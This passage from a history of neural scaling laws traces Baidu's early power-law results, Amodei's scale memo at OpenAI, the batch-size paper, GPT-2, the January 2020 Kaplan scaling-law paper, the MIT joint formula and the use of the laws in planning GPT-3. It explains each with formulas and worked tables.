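A bit is about 0.69 nats. The largest network in the table is not much smaller than GPT-3, which OpenAI described the following year. On a single processor, one pass through the data would take about three months for speech or images, 84 years for the word-level model and 9,600 years for the character-level one. Hestness and colleagues calculated that 1,024 processors could finish a pass in about six days for a leaner version of the word-level model, though the network would not fit in the memory of a single processor.

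They also had a formula for compute. Their character-level model takes 900 operations per parameter for each training sequence of 150 characters, or six per parameter per character. OpenAI published the same count four months later. Combined with Baidu's curves for word-level models, the formula implies that loss scales as compute to the power of about −0.04, so ten times the compute would lower the loss by about 9%. They therefore had all the parts of a compute law, but still no rule for the best split between parameters and data.

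The forecasts for language were probably too optimistic, because the formula has no term for irreducible loss and the targets are close to estimates of that loss for English text. The forecasts also assume recurrent networks, and the authors urged chip makers to provide much more memory for those networks. By then OpenAI had released two language models based on the transformer.

These papers show Baidu researchers using the curves to think about future hardware. They do not show that the company bought processors, collected data or changed a product because of the curves. No public document seems to connect a Baidu product decision to the curves. Internal documents may exist that do, but for now the evidence of internal use is weaker for Baidu than for Bell Labs.

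### Reception in 2017 and 2018

People outside Baidu noticed the study, mostly as a guide to managing projects. In March 2018 the writer of The Morning Paper, a blog that summarised computer science research, called the work of Hestness and colleagues "really wonderful" and thought it could affect company strategies. He recommended using the curves to estimate the return on collecting more data and to test designs on a small scale first. He also wrote that more data put a developer on an "exponential" path of improvement, but corrected this after a reader objected that a power law gives diminishing gains.

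The data-science site KDnuggets ran the same summary of Hestness and colleagues in May. The medical imaging company Aidoc gave similar advice in an undated post, *New Evidence Points to a Potentially Superior Deep Learning Project Management Strategy*. This is a small sample, but these readers saw the study as help with budgeting, and none proposed training a very large language model.

### Where the researchers went

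Amodei left Baidu long before the 2017 study came out. *百度最狠前员工* (roughly "Baidu's fiercest former employee"), a 2026 article in the Chinese business publication Huxiu, dates his departure to the end of 2015. According to Big Technology, he spent ten months at Google Brain and joined OpenAI in 2016. Diamos says in Nutanix's podcast that Amodei understood the implications of the Baidu result and applied them to GPT-2. But if these dates are right, Amodei left about two years before Baidu published curves for language, knowing the speech results and having the impression that the trends were smooth. He may have heard about the later work from former colleagues, though there is no record of this.

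Author lists show other links between Baidu and OpenAI. Rewon Child worked with the Baidu group on a 2017 speech paper, and Hestness and colleagues based one of their two speech networks on designs from that paper. Child also co-wrote OpenAI's scaling-law paper of January 2020. Heewoo Jun co-wrote both the Baidu study and OpenAI's follow-up that October. OpenAI therefore had people who knew Baidu's methods at first hand. They probably brought the ideas with them, but author lists cannot show who suggested what.

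Later papers list Sharan Narang at Google, Mostofa Patwary at Nvidia and Joel Hestness at Cerebras, a chip company where he co-wrote the Cerebras-GPT paper. Hestness and Diamos had probably left Baidu by the time of their 2019 paper, which gives personal e-mail addresses for both. Diamos later co-founded MLCommons, an industry group known for its AI benchmarks, and Lamini, an AI company.

### Did Baidu have the law first and fail to act on it?

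In the published Deep Speech 2 experiments, Amodei and his colleagues varied the data with a fixed network, then varied the network with fixed data. They wrote down a law only for the data. The claim that scaling laws began at Baidu has since become popular. Huxiu describes the Deep Speech 2 result more broadly, as an early form of the scaling laws in which accuracy rose smoothly as the team increased model size, data and compute together.

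Baidu has a strong claim to the deep learning scaling law for data, which relates a model's error to the amount of training data. It published this law two years before OpenAI's paper, and four years before it for speech. But Baidu had no formula combining model size and data, and no rule for dividing a compute budget between them, so it did not have the law that OpenAI later used to plan its models.

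It is harder to judge whether Baidu failed to act, partly because its results gave little reason to build large language models. With more data, error fell much faster in speech and images than in language, so a manager who trusted the curves would sensibly have spent the money on speech and images first.

The curves also did not show what a lower loss on text would be useful for. Diamos recalls that speech recognition systems then used language models "basically as a spell check". For that purpose, a 14% lower loss was hardly worth ten times the data. Spending large sums on language models made sense only to someone who expected a low enough loss to bring other abilities, such as answering questions or writing programs. In 2024 Diamos said that his group had understood the implications and had seen the curves as a "repeatable recipe for intelligence". But the papers he co-wrote at the time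 argue for better accuracy, products and hardware.

Trouble inside the company may also have mattered. The newsletter Big Technology reports that the lab fell apart after fights over control of the technology, interference from China and an exodus of staff. It places this before the founding of OpenAI at the end of 2015. That is too early for a complete collapse, because the lab published the results of its 50 GPU-years of experiments two years later. The researchers may have lost a powerful supporter when Ng left in March 2017, nine months before the study appeared, but there is no evidence that anyone at Baidu proposed a very large language model and was turned down.

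## OpenAI's belief in scale, 2017 to 2019

When Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016, he had already co-written a Baidu paper that measured a power law for speech recognition errors. Over the next three years he wrote a memo on the importance of scale. He and his colleagues also measured how fast computing budgets were growing, studied how to spread training over more processors and built GPT-2. They clearly believed in scale long before OpenAI published its scaling laws in January 2020, but it is much less certain that they had measured a scaling law that early.

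### The Big Blob of Compute

Amodei called his memo "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" and circulated it only inside OpenAI. The journalist Kevin Roose obtained a copy more than 25 pages long and posted the first ten pages in 2026, just before his book on the AI industry came out.

Amodei thought that most AI researchers were being too clever, designing elaborate fixes for their models' problems when a larger model would have worked better. In his view, intelligent behaviour comes mostly from a large amount of computing capacity with little built-in structure, which training then shapes. He compared this to making snowflakes, which form under the right conditions but can't be built from shards of ice with tweezers. The raw material stands for compute, the size of the chamber for the number of parameters, and the waiting time for the amount of experience. Temperature, pressure and humidity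 stand for the network's shape and for normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a workable range.

Amodei took a similar view of safety. He preferred to get the general conditions of training right, while some researchers, including those at Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted detailed protocols to stop models from misbehaving.

According to Roose, Amodei based the idea on his experience at Baidu and the observation that animals with bigger brains are usually smarter. Roose calls it a "hunch" and mentions no fitted curve, exponent or forecast. The passages he quotes contain no numbers either. In them, a maker of snowflakes needs "enough raw material" and "a large enough chamber", and has to wait "long enough", whereas a scaling law would quantify how much is needed.

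The snowflake comparison also leaves out the trade-off between model size and training data. Training compute is roughly 6·N·D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a lab with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model only by using fewer tokens. A reader who accepted the whole passage would still not know whether to spend the next million dollars on parameters or on tokens.

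Roose describes the unpublished pages as dense, technical and mainly about why other safety researchers' proposals would fail. They could include a measurement, but nothing in his description suggests one.

Several early OpenAI employees told Roose that the memo had changed how they thought about AI and convinced them that scale mattered more than they had supposed. Roose also credits it with the decision to scale up language models, which led to GPT-2 and GPT-3. That is plausible, but the evidence is what people remembered years later. Amodei says the memo was not specifically about language models, because OpenAI was also working on robotics and game-playing systems at the time.

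### The date of the memo

Roose dates the memo to 2017, before the first GPT model. Amodei also gave 2017 in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, but said that GPT-1 "had just come out" when he wrote the memo. GPT-1 came out in June 2018, according to Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm.

Both of Amodei's statements could be roughly right. In the same interview he says his colleague Alec Radford was working on GPT-1 in 2017, so he may have been thinking of results that OpenAI had not yet released. He also says he wrote the memo a couple of years before Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", which makes a similar case for relying on computation. Sutton published the essay in March 2019, which fits a memo from 2017 better than one from the middle of 2018. A date on the original memo would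 settle when it was written.

Amodei told Patel that he thought the memo had listed seven things that matter: the amount of compute, the amount of data, the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, a training objective that keeps working at any scale, and two conditions that keep the calculation numerically stable. This list doesn't include the number of parameters, which is part of the snowflake comparison. He probably remembers the argument well but its details less well.

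He also said that he still held the same hypothesis, and that the scaling laws for language models were "one example" of what it predicts, so he treated the hypothesis and the laws as distinct.

### Counting compute in 2018

In 2018 Amodei and his colleague Danny Hernandez published "AI and Compute", which estimated how much computation went into the largest AI training runs since 2012. According to OpenAI's summary, the figure had doubled every 3.4 months and grown more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years, the traditional pace of improvement in computer chips, would have produced only a sevenfold increase.

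The result is a numerical trend in compute over time, which is easy to confuse with a scaling law. It reflects how much developers chose to spend and how much hardware they could get, but it doesn't measure how much performance they gained. In its summary, OpenAI calls compute a "key component" of progress and advises people to prepare for systems far beyond those of the day, but doesn't estimate how good such systems would be.

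Predicting that would have required a second curve, from compute to performance, and the prediction would have depended heavily on its slope. Baidu's word-level results imply an exponent of about −0.04 for compute. With that exponent, 300,000 times the compute would lower the loss by about 40%, ignoring any floor on the loss. With an exponent of −0.1, the loss would fall by about 72%. "AI and Compute" is compatible with either exponent, and with a trend in which the extra spending barely improved performance.

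### The gradient noise scale

A developer who wants to train with ten times the compute in a reasonable time usually has to share the work among many processors, and there is a limit to how far that helps. In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (December 2018), McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei offered a way to predict that limit. They cited the growth in compute as the reason the problem mattered.

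A network learns by processing a batch of examples, estimating the direction in which its loss falls fastest (the gradient), and adjusting its weights slightly in that direction. Each example gives a slightly different direction. Averaging over a larger batch reduces this noise, and several processors can share the work. But once the average is accurate, more examples hardly improve it.

McCandlish and colleagues worked out how much a single step can lower the loss if its length is ideal:

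improvement = (largest possible improvement) / (1 + 𝓑/B)

B is the batch size and 𝓑 is the gradient noise scale, the batch size at which noise and signal are about equal. A batch equal to the noise scale achieves half the largest possible improvement. A batch ten times smaller achieves about 9%, and one ten times larger about 91%. Below the noise scale, doubling the batch therefore nearly doubles the progress of each step. Far above it, most of the extra computation is wasted.

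The exact noise scale takes a lot of computation, so they mostly used a simpler version, the total variance of the gradient across examples divided by the squared length of the average gradient. Researchers can measure this during ordinary training with little extra computation.

For a whole training run, they derived a trade-off between the number of steps, S, and the number of examples processed, E:

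(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

S_min and E_min are the smallest numbers of training steps and examples with which a model could reach a given level of performance. Suppose a run needs at least 10,000 steps and 10 million examples. With a batch of 1,000, it takes 20,000 steps and 20 million examples, twice the minimum of each. Cutting the steps to 11,000 would require a batch of 10,000 and 110 million examples. The run would finish in a little over half the time if the hardware could process each larger batch as quickly as a smaller one, but it would use 5.5 times the compute.

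"An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training" compared its predictions with training runs in image recognition, language modelling and games. The largest useful batch ranged from about 20 for a small image model to over 10 million for OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2. The simple noise scale usually predicted it to within a factor of ten, but the prediction was much too low for two small image-generating models. OpenAI lacked the computing power to test the full version of Dota properly, so the paper gives only a lower bound for it.

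This quantitative law about training predicts a useful batch size, whereas a scaling law predicts the loss. In one experiment, though, the researchers came close to studying how loss depends on model size. They trained LSTM language models of several sizes on a standard collection of about a billion words to check whether the noise scale depended on model size. It hardly did when they compared the models at the same loss. The researchers reported that the larger models eventually reached a lower loss, but they didn't fit a formula for how much lower.

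OpenAI therefore had measurements of loss for language models of different sizes by the end of 2018, but was using them to study batch sizes. Among their general expectations, McCandlish and colleagues wrote that "larger models often achieve better loss", a fairly cautious statement of the ordinary belief in scale. The wording is only modest evidence that they had no formula relating loss to model size, since they could have left one out of a paper on batch sizes.

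The paper still mattered for the scaling laws. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei went on to co-write the January 2020 paper, which used the critical batch size to estimate how much compute a run would need if trained efficiently. In the earlier paper, they had also used simple theory to suggest the form of a relation and tested it with experiments across a wide range, a method they would use again.

### GPT-2

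In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which it had trained in four sizes. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters, and the larger versions generally did better. This was the closest OpenAI had come in public to a scaling experiment on transformers.

Four model sizes trained on the same collection of text are enough to sketch a curve of loss against parameters. But a power law with a floor has three constants, so only one measurement is left to check the fit. And because the collection stayed the same, the results didn't show how much more text a larger model needs. A developer could reasonably have concluded that a fifth, larger model would be better still, and roughly guessed by how much.

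Amodei remembers being impressed instead by GPT-2's attempts at translation. He told a16z that people could give the model five English sentences with their French translations and then a sixth sentence in English, and it would translate the sixth. The translation was terrible, almost worse than looking up each word in a dictionary, but Amodei and his colleagues thought it was the start of something amazing. They reasoned that predicting the next word is such a rich task that a model could keep learning from it as it grew. He also mentioned earlier patterns that they expected to continue, but did not say what these patterns were or whether anyone had fitted curves to them.

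Amodei told Patel that OpenAI was also measuring the effect of broader data. GPT-1 was trained on perhaps a billion words of literary text, and the team tested how well it predicted other kinds of writing. Getting better at predicting literary text did not help much with the other kinds. That changed only with GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on web pages that people had linked to on Reddit. If Amodei remembers this correctly, some of the improvement between the two models came from more varied data rather than scale, so they are a poor basis for a scaling law.

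### When the systematic measurements began

The best account of how the measurements started comes from Jared Kaplan, a theoretical physicist at Johns Hopkins University who began working with OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. In his June 2025 talk *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*, he recalled asking "the dumbest possible question". He had heard throughout the 2010s that big data was important, so he wanted to know how big it should be and how much it helped. People also said that larger models performed better, and he and his colleagues asked how much better.

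He remembered meeting brilliant researchers who said that learning converges exponentially, and asking them whether they were sure it wasn't a power law. If, for example, the error falls from 20% to 10% when the data doubles from one unit to two, both curves fit the measurements. An exponential decline would halve the error again with each further unit, to about 0.04% at ten units, while a power law would halve it only with each further doubling, to 2%. A laboratory that assumed the exponential when the power law was correct would underestimate the error at ten units by a factor of about fifty.

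Kaplan said that by 2019 the team was looking at compute, dataset size and network size across many orders of magnitude, and that the precision of the trends "really blew us away". He was recalling this about six years later, but other evidence supports the date. The batch-size paper from December 2018, which already lists him with OpenAI, reports loss at different model sizes but gives no formula connecting them. The footnote in the January 2020 paper implies that the later work was complete before September 2019. If the footnote is accurate, most of the systematic work probably took place in the first eight or nine months of 2019, although the first experiments could have been earlier.

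Amodei's recollections are harder to reconcile, and he gave them in answer to different questions. When Patel asked what the scaling hypothesis amounted to in 2026, he said he had held it since 2017. When a16z asked what had made him confident in scaling laws, he pointed to GPT-2 in 2019. When Fortune (2023) asked why he had left OpenAI, he described a group there that believed, "in the wake of making GPT-2 and GPT-3", that more compute would keep improving models with almost no end. These answers are consistent if he formed the hypothesis in 2017 or 2018, became confident in 2019 and by 2020 belonged to a group that wanted to build on it. He does not date a fitted law to before 2019 in any of them.

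### Whether OpenAI had the law from 2017

The case for 2017 has some substance, because Amodei had more than a hunch. He knew of a real power law from Baidu, and he set out a general hypothesis about scale in a 25-page argument that scale mattered more than nearly everything else his field was working on. Most people who believed that bigger models were better had not made such an argument in writing. His colleagues took the hypothesis seriously enough to change their research.

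But the hypothesis would have been difficult to disprove. If a model with ten times the parameters had turned out barely better, a believer could have blamed the data, the length of training or the numerical stability, since all of these had to be right as well. A fitted law can be defended in similar ways, and Baidu's researchers did attribute their worst deviations to poor tuning. With a fitted line, though, they could see when a result was disappointing, by how much, and whether more tuning brought it back to the line.

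Amodei also had no theory from which to calculate the missing numbers. He told Patel in August 2023 that scaling was almost entirely an empirical fact, without a satisfying explanation. If there was still no such explanation after several years of published scaling laws, OpenAI could have learned the exponents for its language models only by training many of them and measuring the results. OpenAI therefore cannot have known the law before it made those measurements, and the available evidence suggests it made most of them in 2019.

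The evidence therefore supports the second reading much better. OpenAI strongly and explicitly believed in scale from 2017 or 2018, but most likely did not have its scaling law for language models until 2019. The memo, as Roose describes it, does not change this conclusion, though an internal plot dated 2017 or 2018 with a line fitted to loss against model size would.

OpenAI's belief in scale was useful even without a scaling law, because it gave the company a reason to train a model of 1.5 billion parameters before it could calculate how good the model would be. The researchers could afford to train a model of that size and see how well it worked. A model a hundred times larger would cost far more, and a wrong guess about its size or training data would be much harder to correct.

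## OpenAI's scaling-law paper of January 2020

OpenAI's January 2020 paper gave developers a way to estimate how good a much larger language model would be before they paid to train it. Kaplan and colleagues predicted a transformer's loss from its parameter count, amount of training data or training compute, and from some combinations of these. They also derived a rule for allocating a growing compute budget. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led the work, and the paper credits Dario Amodei with guidance throughout.

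### The measurements

OpenAI trained the models on WebText2, an enlarged version of the text collection it had used for GPT-2. WebText2 contained about 20 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to, or 23 billion tokens. The newest links date from October 2018, so OpenAI cannot have run experiments on the full collection before then. This fits the view that OpenAI did most of the systematic work in 2019.

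The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the training sets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. A standard run had 250,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, or nearly six passes through the largest training set.

A law that predicts loss from the number of parameters, N, is useful only if their arrangement matters little, so Kaplan and colleagues trained networks of equal size but different shapes. Over a wide range of shapes, the loss varied by only a few percent. A network with 6 very wide layers, for example, came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design. A developer could therefore plan a larger model without first searching for the ideal number of layers.

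OpenAI's researchers also tested the models on books, Wikipedia and other web text. The loss was slightly higher there than on WebText2, but it fell with model size at nearly the same rate. The trend therefore did not depend on the peculiarities of pages popular on Reddit.

### A law for each resource

The three basic laws are

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

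L is the loss in nats per token, D is the number of training tokens, and C is the training compute in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Each law applies only when the other resources do not limit the model's performance. The large constants depend on how the developer splits text into tokens, and Kaplan and colleagues attach no deeper meaning to them.

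| Resource | Exponent | Fall in loss with ten times as much | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% | about 9,100 times |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 20% | about 1,500 times |
| Training compute | 0.050 | 11% | about 1 million times |

The data law has the narrowest basis. Kaplan and colleagues measured it by training a single model design of about 700 million parameters on subsets of WebText2 until the test loss stopped falling. The subsets covered about three orders of magnitude in size, compared with six for the models.

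The researchers corrected the compute law for batch size. Their raw measurements, made with a fixed batch size, gave an exponent of 0.057. The largest useful batch grows as the loss falls, so a fixed batch wastes compute in some runs. Using their 2018 theory of batch sizes, they estimated the minimum compute each run would have needed, which changed the exponent to 0.050. They recommended the corrected law for predictions.

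### Parameters and data together

To predict the loss when both model size and data are limited, Kaplan and colleagues proposed

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

Kaplan and his colleagues chose the form of their combined equation so that it turns into the parameter law when data is unlimited and into the data law when the model is unlimited. They also wanted the penalty for limited data to shrink as 1/D for very large datasets, as simple statistics suggests, but admitted that support for this condition was much weaker.

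Fitting the formula gave α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10¹³ and D_c = 1.8 × 10¹³. With these values, a model with 1 billion parameters has a predicted loss of 2.32 with unlimited data, 2.37 with 22 billion tokens and 2.79 with 1 billion tokens. Making the model ten times larger lowers the predicted loss from 2.32 to 1.95 with unlimited data, but only from 2.79 to 2.75 with 1 billion tokens.

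The formula fitted well except on the smallest dataset, where one pass through the text took only 40 training steps. It implies that the data must grow as N^0.74 to keep the penalty for limited data constant, so a model eight times larger needs about five times the text.

### The allocation rule

The joint formula assumes that training continues until the test loss stops improving. A developer with a fixed compute budget may do better by stopping earlier, so the researchers derived the allocation rule from a different formula:

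L(N, S) = (N_c/N)^0.077 + (2,100/S)^0.76

S is the number of training steps, adjusted to what a run with very large batches would need. The first term is the loss after unlimited training, and the second is the extra loss from stopping early. Under a fixed compute budget, a larger model lowers the first term but leaves fewer steps, which raises the second. The total loss is lowest when the second term is about 10% of the first.

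Developers usually trained models for much longer than was compute-efficient. Kaplan and colleagues assumed that a typical run ended with the loss about 2% above the level the model would eventually reach with more training. They calculated that a model 2.7 times larger could reach the same loss with 65% less compute, in about an eighth as many steps. Larger models learned more from each token, so training a large model briefly took less compute than training a smaller one for longer.

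With more compute, the best model size then grows as

N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

The exponent of 0.73 comes directly from the training runs. The formula for N and S predicts 0.71, so the two methods agree well, although both use the same runs.

For ten times the compute, the rule multiplies parameters by 10^0.73, or about 5.4, and tokens by 10^0.27, or about 1.9. The paper's constants turn this into a plan:

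| Minimum compute (petaflop-days) | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 billion | 20 billion | 15 | 2.66 |
| 10 | 7.0 billion | 37 billion | 5.3 | 2.37 |
| 100 | 37 billion | 69 billion | 1.8 | 2.11 |

These budgets assume very small batches, which use the least compute but take the most steps. A run at the paper's recommended batch size would use about twice as much compute. Most of the additional tokens go into larger batches, and the number of steps grows only as C^0.03. With enough processors, a run with ten times the compute might therefore take hardly any more steps.

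A model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. This gives developers some leeway, but it also makes the best size hard to measure, because models well away from it do nearly as well.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that "big models may be more important than big data". DeepMind's 2022 measurements contradicted that conclusion, and *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) is one of the later attempts to explain the disagreement.

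### Two trends that cannot both continue

The researchers knew that their laws could not all hold indefinitely. Under their allocation rule, the amount of training data grows slowly as compute increases. The data law sets a minimum loss for any given amount of text, however large the model is. With enough compute, the compute law predicts a loss below that minimum.

The published constants show where this happens:

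| Minimum compute (petaflop-days) | Tokens under the rule | Loss predicted from compute | Lowest loss that the data allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 billion | 2.66 | 2.12 |
| 10,000 | 240 billion | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 100,000 | 450 billion | 1.49 | 1.58 |

Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at about 10,000 petaflop-days, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, though their constants imply about a quarter as many tokens. They warned that all these estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, because small changes in the exponents move the crossing a long way.

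They conjectured that a model at the crossing might have learned everything reliable that text can teach it, and that its loss there, about 1.7 nats per token, would be the irreducible loss of language. Alternatively, one of the fitted trends might simply have been wrong. They said that the laws must break down at or before that point.

The paper lists other reasons for caution. The researchers had no solid theory for any of the laws, so they found it hard to say when the laws could be trusted. They had not tried higher learning rates for short training runs, which might benefit from them. They also had not adjusted the techniques that prevent overfitting (learning the training text too closely) to suit each combination of model and data.

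### The MIT formula

When OpenAI's paper appeared, Rosenfeld and colleagues had already published a joint formula for model size and data. Its core is the sum given earlier, E + A/N^α + B/D^β. A power law goes wrong for a very small model or dataset, because the predicted error keeps growing, when in practice it cannot get much worse than random guessing. They therefore put the sum inside a second formula, which simplifies to

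error = ε₀ · e / √(e² + η²)

Here e is the sum, ε₀ is the error of random guessing and η is a fitted constant. When e is much larger than η, the error is close to ε₀. When e is much smaller than η, the error is nearly proportional to e and so follows the power laws.

They tested this on six image collections, including ordinary photographs, textures and aircraft, and three text collections, ranging from 0.9 million words of news to 100 million words of Wikipedia. For each collection, they trained models at 42 to 49 combinations of model and data size. They mostly changed the width of the network and kept all other settings fixed. A developer could therefore specify the large model completely in advance, whereas the Baidu team had searched for good settings at each data size.

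In the extrapolation test described earlier, the predictions for ImageNet were off by 4.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7%. On the Wikipedia text, they were off by 0.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.7%. The loss on text changes slowly with scale, so even a crude prediction would be fairly close, which makes the text result less impressive. The predictions were poor when the small models had barely improved on random guessing.

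The formula probably overestimated the irreducible loss. Its fitted constants imply a minimum of about 3.2 nats per word for the Wikipedia text, while OpenAI's conjecture for web text comes to about 2.4. The minimum can differ between texts, but a model of 41 million parameters is also too small to give a reliable estimate of it.

In a December 2019 version of the MIT paper, Rosenfeld and colleagues also point out that training compute is proportional to model size times dataset size if the number of passes through the data stays the same. They then derive the condition for reaching a given error with the least compute. The same calculation gives an allocation rule, but they do not work out the rule's exponents or test it.

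Their fitted constants for the Wikipedia text give N ∝ C^0.57 and D ∝ C^0.43, which is much closer to DeepMind's 2022 result than OpenAI's rule. The ImageNet exponents are 0.55 and 0.45. The agreement may be luck, since the two smaller text collections give parameter exponents of 0.70 and 0.82. It would have been unwise to rely on these figures when planning a model with billions of parameters, but the method for finding how to split compute between parameters and data was public before OpenAI's paper.

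### Credit and novelty

Kaplan and colleagues describe Baidu's work on model size and data as perhaps the closest to theirs, but point out that the two disagree on how much more data a larger model needs. In the results of Hestness and colleagues at Baidu, a word-level model ten times larger needed roughly 20 to 30 times the data, compared with only about 5.5 times under OpenAI's joint formula.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" has a footnote that dates the MIT paper after OpenAI's own work, and its main text describes the MIT paper as "very recent work" with a similar formula. The bibliography lists the MIT paper as two separate papers.

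In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), Rosenfeld describes the order differently. He writes that "following our work", OpenAI presented very similar results for language and confirmed them at a much larger scale. Both accounts can be true, because his earlier paper came out before OpenAI's, but OpenAI may have finished its experiments before reading it. The formulas give some support to the view that OpenAI worked independently. OpenAI's joint formula has a different structure from Rosenfeld's and no irreducible loss, and OpenAI justifies it with different arguments.

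Later researchers do not always distinguish between the formulas. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) credits Rosenfeld and colleagues with what is, to its authors' knowledge, the first formula of this kind to take several inputs, and says that OpenAI used the same one. The second claim is roughly right for OpenAI's formula in model size and training steps, though that formula has no floor, but not for its formula in model size and data. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), by contrast, fits the MIT formula and OpenAI's joint formula as separate candidates.

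Others had already published a data law and a joint formula. OpenAI's main additions were a law for training compute and an allocation rule with measured exponents. The paper also gave a formula for the loss partway through training, which the allocation rule depended on.

The scale of OpenAI's experiments was arguably as important as the formulas. To plan a language model with 10 billion parameters, the MIT team would have had to extrapolate its curve about 250-fold, and OpenAI only about sevenfold.

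### Images, video and mathematics

Kaplan and colleagues expected similar laws for other kinds of data. In October 2020, Henighan and colleagues tested this with transformers that predicted images, video, pictures with captions and the answers to computer-generated mathematics problems. They credit Amodei with advocating such a broad study. They also say that research on predictable scaling in modern neural networks began with Baidu's 2017 paper, a useful acknowledgement because OpenAI has the strongest rival claim.

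The images were about 100 million pictures from the web, shrunk to between 8 × 8 and 64 × 64 pixels. The video was about 100 hours of very short clips. A power law with a floor fitted the loss well in these fields.

| Data | Irreducible loss (nats per token) | Exponent for parameters | Growth of best model size with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 3.12 | 0.24 | C^0.64 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.20 | 0.13 | C^0.65 |
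| Video | 1.01 | 0.24 | C^0.71 |
| Mathematics, harder than in training | 0.28 | 0.16 | C^0.69 |
| Language, for comparison | not measurable | 0.070 | C^0.73 |

The floors depend on what a token stands for, so they are not comparable across rows. For 8 × 8 images, models with about a billion parameters came within a few nats per image of the floor, out of roughly 600, so they were nearly perfect at predicting them. Getting that close on larger images would have taken far more compute than anyone had.

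Scaling up a model could still make it more useful when its loss was already close to the floor. The researchers adapted their 32 × 32 image models to name the objects in photographs, and accuracy kept improving with model size even where the loss on predicting images had almost stopped falling.

The last column of the table surprised Henighan and colleagues most. The best model size grew at close to C^0.7 in every field, even though the loss fell at very different rates. This implies that data should grow only as about N^0.4, so a model ten times larger needs about 2.5 times the data. They noted that this ran against conventional wisdom and took it as a sign that the finding from language models applied generally.

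The agreement was weaker confirmation than it seemed, because the same laboratory had produced all the results with similar models and much the same training procedure. A mistake in that procedure could have biased every exponent in the same direction. The researchers had also not yet trained models in the range where the rule would give far fewer tokens than parameters.

They also found the contradiction between the compute and data laws with small images. Changing the exponent for the best model size by 5% moved the point where the two laws cross a long way. They now proposed a different explanation, as a plausible hypothesis for future work: large models learn more than small ones from a single pass through their data, so the compute law included an improvement that must end once one pass teaches a model all it can. After that, the loss would follow the slower data law, and the best balance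 between parameters and data might change.

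## GPT-3 and the use of the laws before publication

On 28 May 2020, four months after its first scaling-law paper, OpenAI published *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. The paper reported that GPT-3 was ten times larger than any earlier language model that used all its parameters on every token. GPT-3 could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples, with no further training.

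GPT-3 is the best case for checking whether OpenAI relied on the laws before publishing them, because the company could train it only once. A software bug left some test material in the training text, and Brown, Mann and colleagues wrote that retraining the model would have cost too much. OpenAI had to choose the number of parameters and tokens in advance.

### When the planning took place

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. If the footnote in the January 2020 paper is accurate, Kaplan and his colleagues had finished their scaling-law experiments by that September. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 on a Microsoft cluster of Nvidia V100 graphics processors.

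The GPT-3 paper does not give the date training began, but two clues help narrow it down. Much of the training text came from monthly collections of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, from 2016 to 2019, so the final dataset cannot be older than 2019. Tom Brown, an engineer and the paper's first author, also mentioned in a talk recorded in August 2020 that the team was working on the model when Google's T5 language model was published in October 2019 (Brown, 2020, *First Public Talk on GPT-3 by Tom Brown*).

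Brown also said that another group at OpenAI was putting the scaling laws together while his team was starting on GPT-3. Planning for GPT-3 therefore overlapped with the scaling-law research and was under way at least three months before OpenAI published the laws. Brown was speaking only three months after GPT-3 appeared, and colleagues could easily have corrected the T5 detail if it was wrong.

The main training run is harder to date. If each V100 sustained 30 trillion operations per second, out of an advertised peak of about 125 trillion, 1,000 of them would have needed about four months to train GPT-3, and 10,000 would have needed 12 days. The run could have started in late 2019 or early 2020, so some or all of it may have happened after the laws were public. But any influence the laws had would have been on the design, which OpenAI had to settle before the run.

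### What the team wrote about the laws

In its list of contributions, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* credits Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with predicting that a giant language model would keep improving, and with applying scaling laws to "help predict and guide model and data scaling decisions". This is the most direct published evidence that OpenAI used the laws internally. The list appeared with the model, before anyone had much reason to argue about who knew the laws first.

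In a caption in the same paper, the researchers are more specific about this guidance, citing the January analysis as the reason they "train much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". They compare a GPT-3 model of 2.7 billion parameters with Facebook's RoBERTa, whose large version had 355 million. Both took about 50 petaflop-days to train, because RoBERTa processed roughly seven times as many tokens.

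OpenAI had also found earlier that the shape of a network hardly affected its loss, so the team chose the number and width of the layers to suit the processors. They used the gradient noise scale from the 2018 paper to help choose batch sizes, which ranged from half a million tokens for the smallest models to 3.2 million for the largest.

OpenAI trained eight sizes of GPT-3:

| Parameters | Layers | Training tokens |
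|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 12 | 300 billion |
| 350 million | 24 | 300 billion |
| 760 million | 24 | 300 billion |
| 1.3 billion | 24 | 300 billion |
| 2.7 billion | 32 | 300 billion |
| 6.7 billion | 32 | 300 billion |
| 13 billion | 40 | 300 billion |
| 175 billion | 96 | 300 billion |

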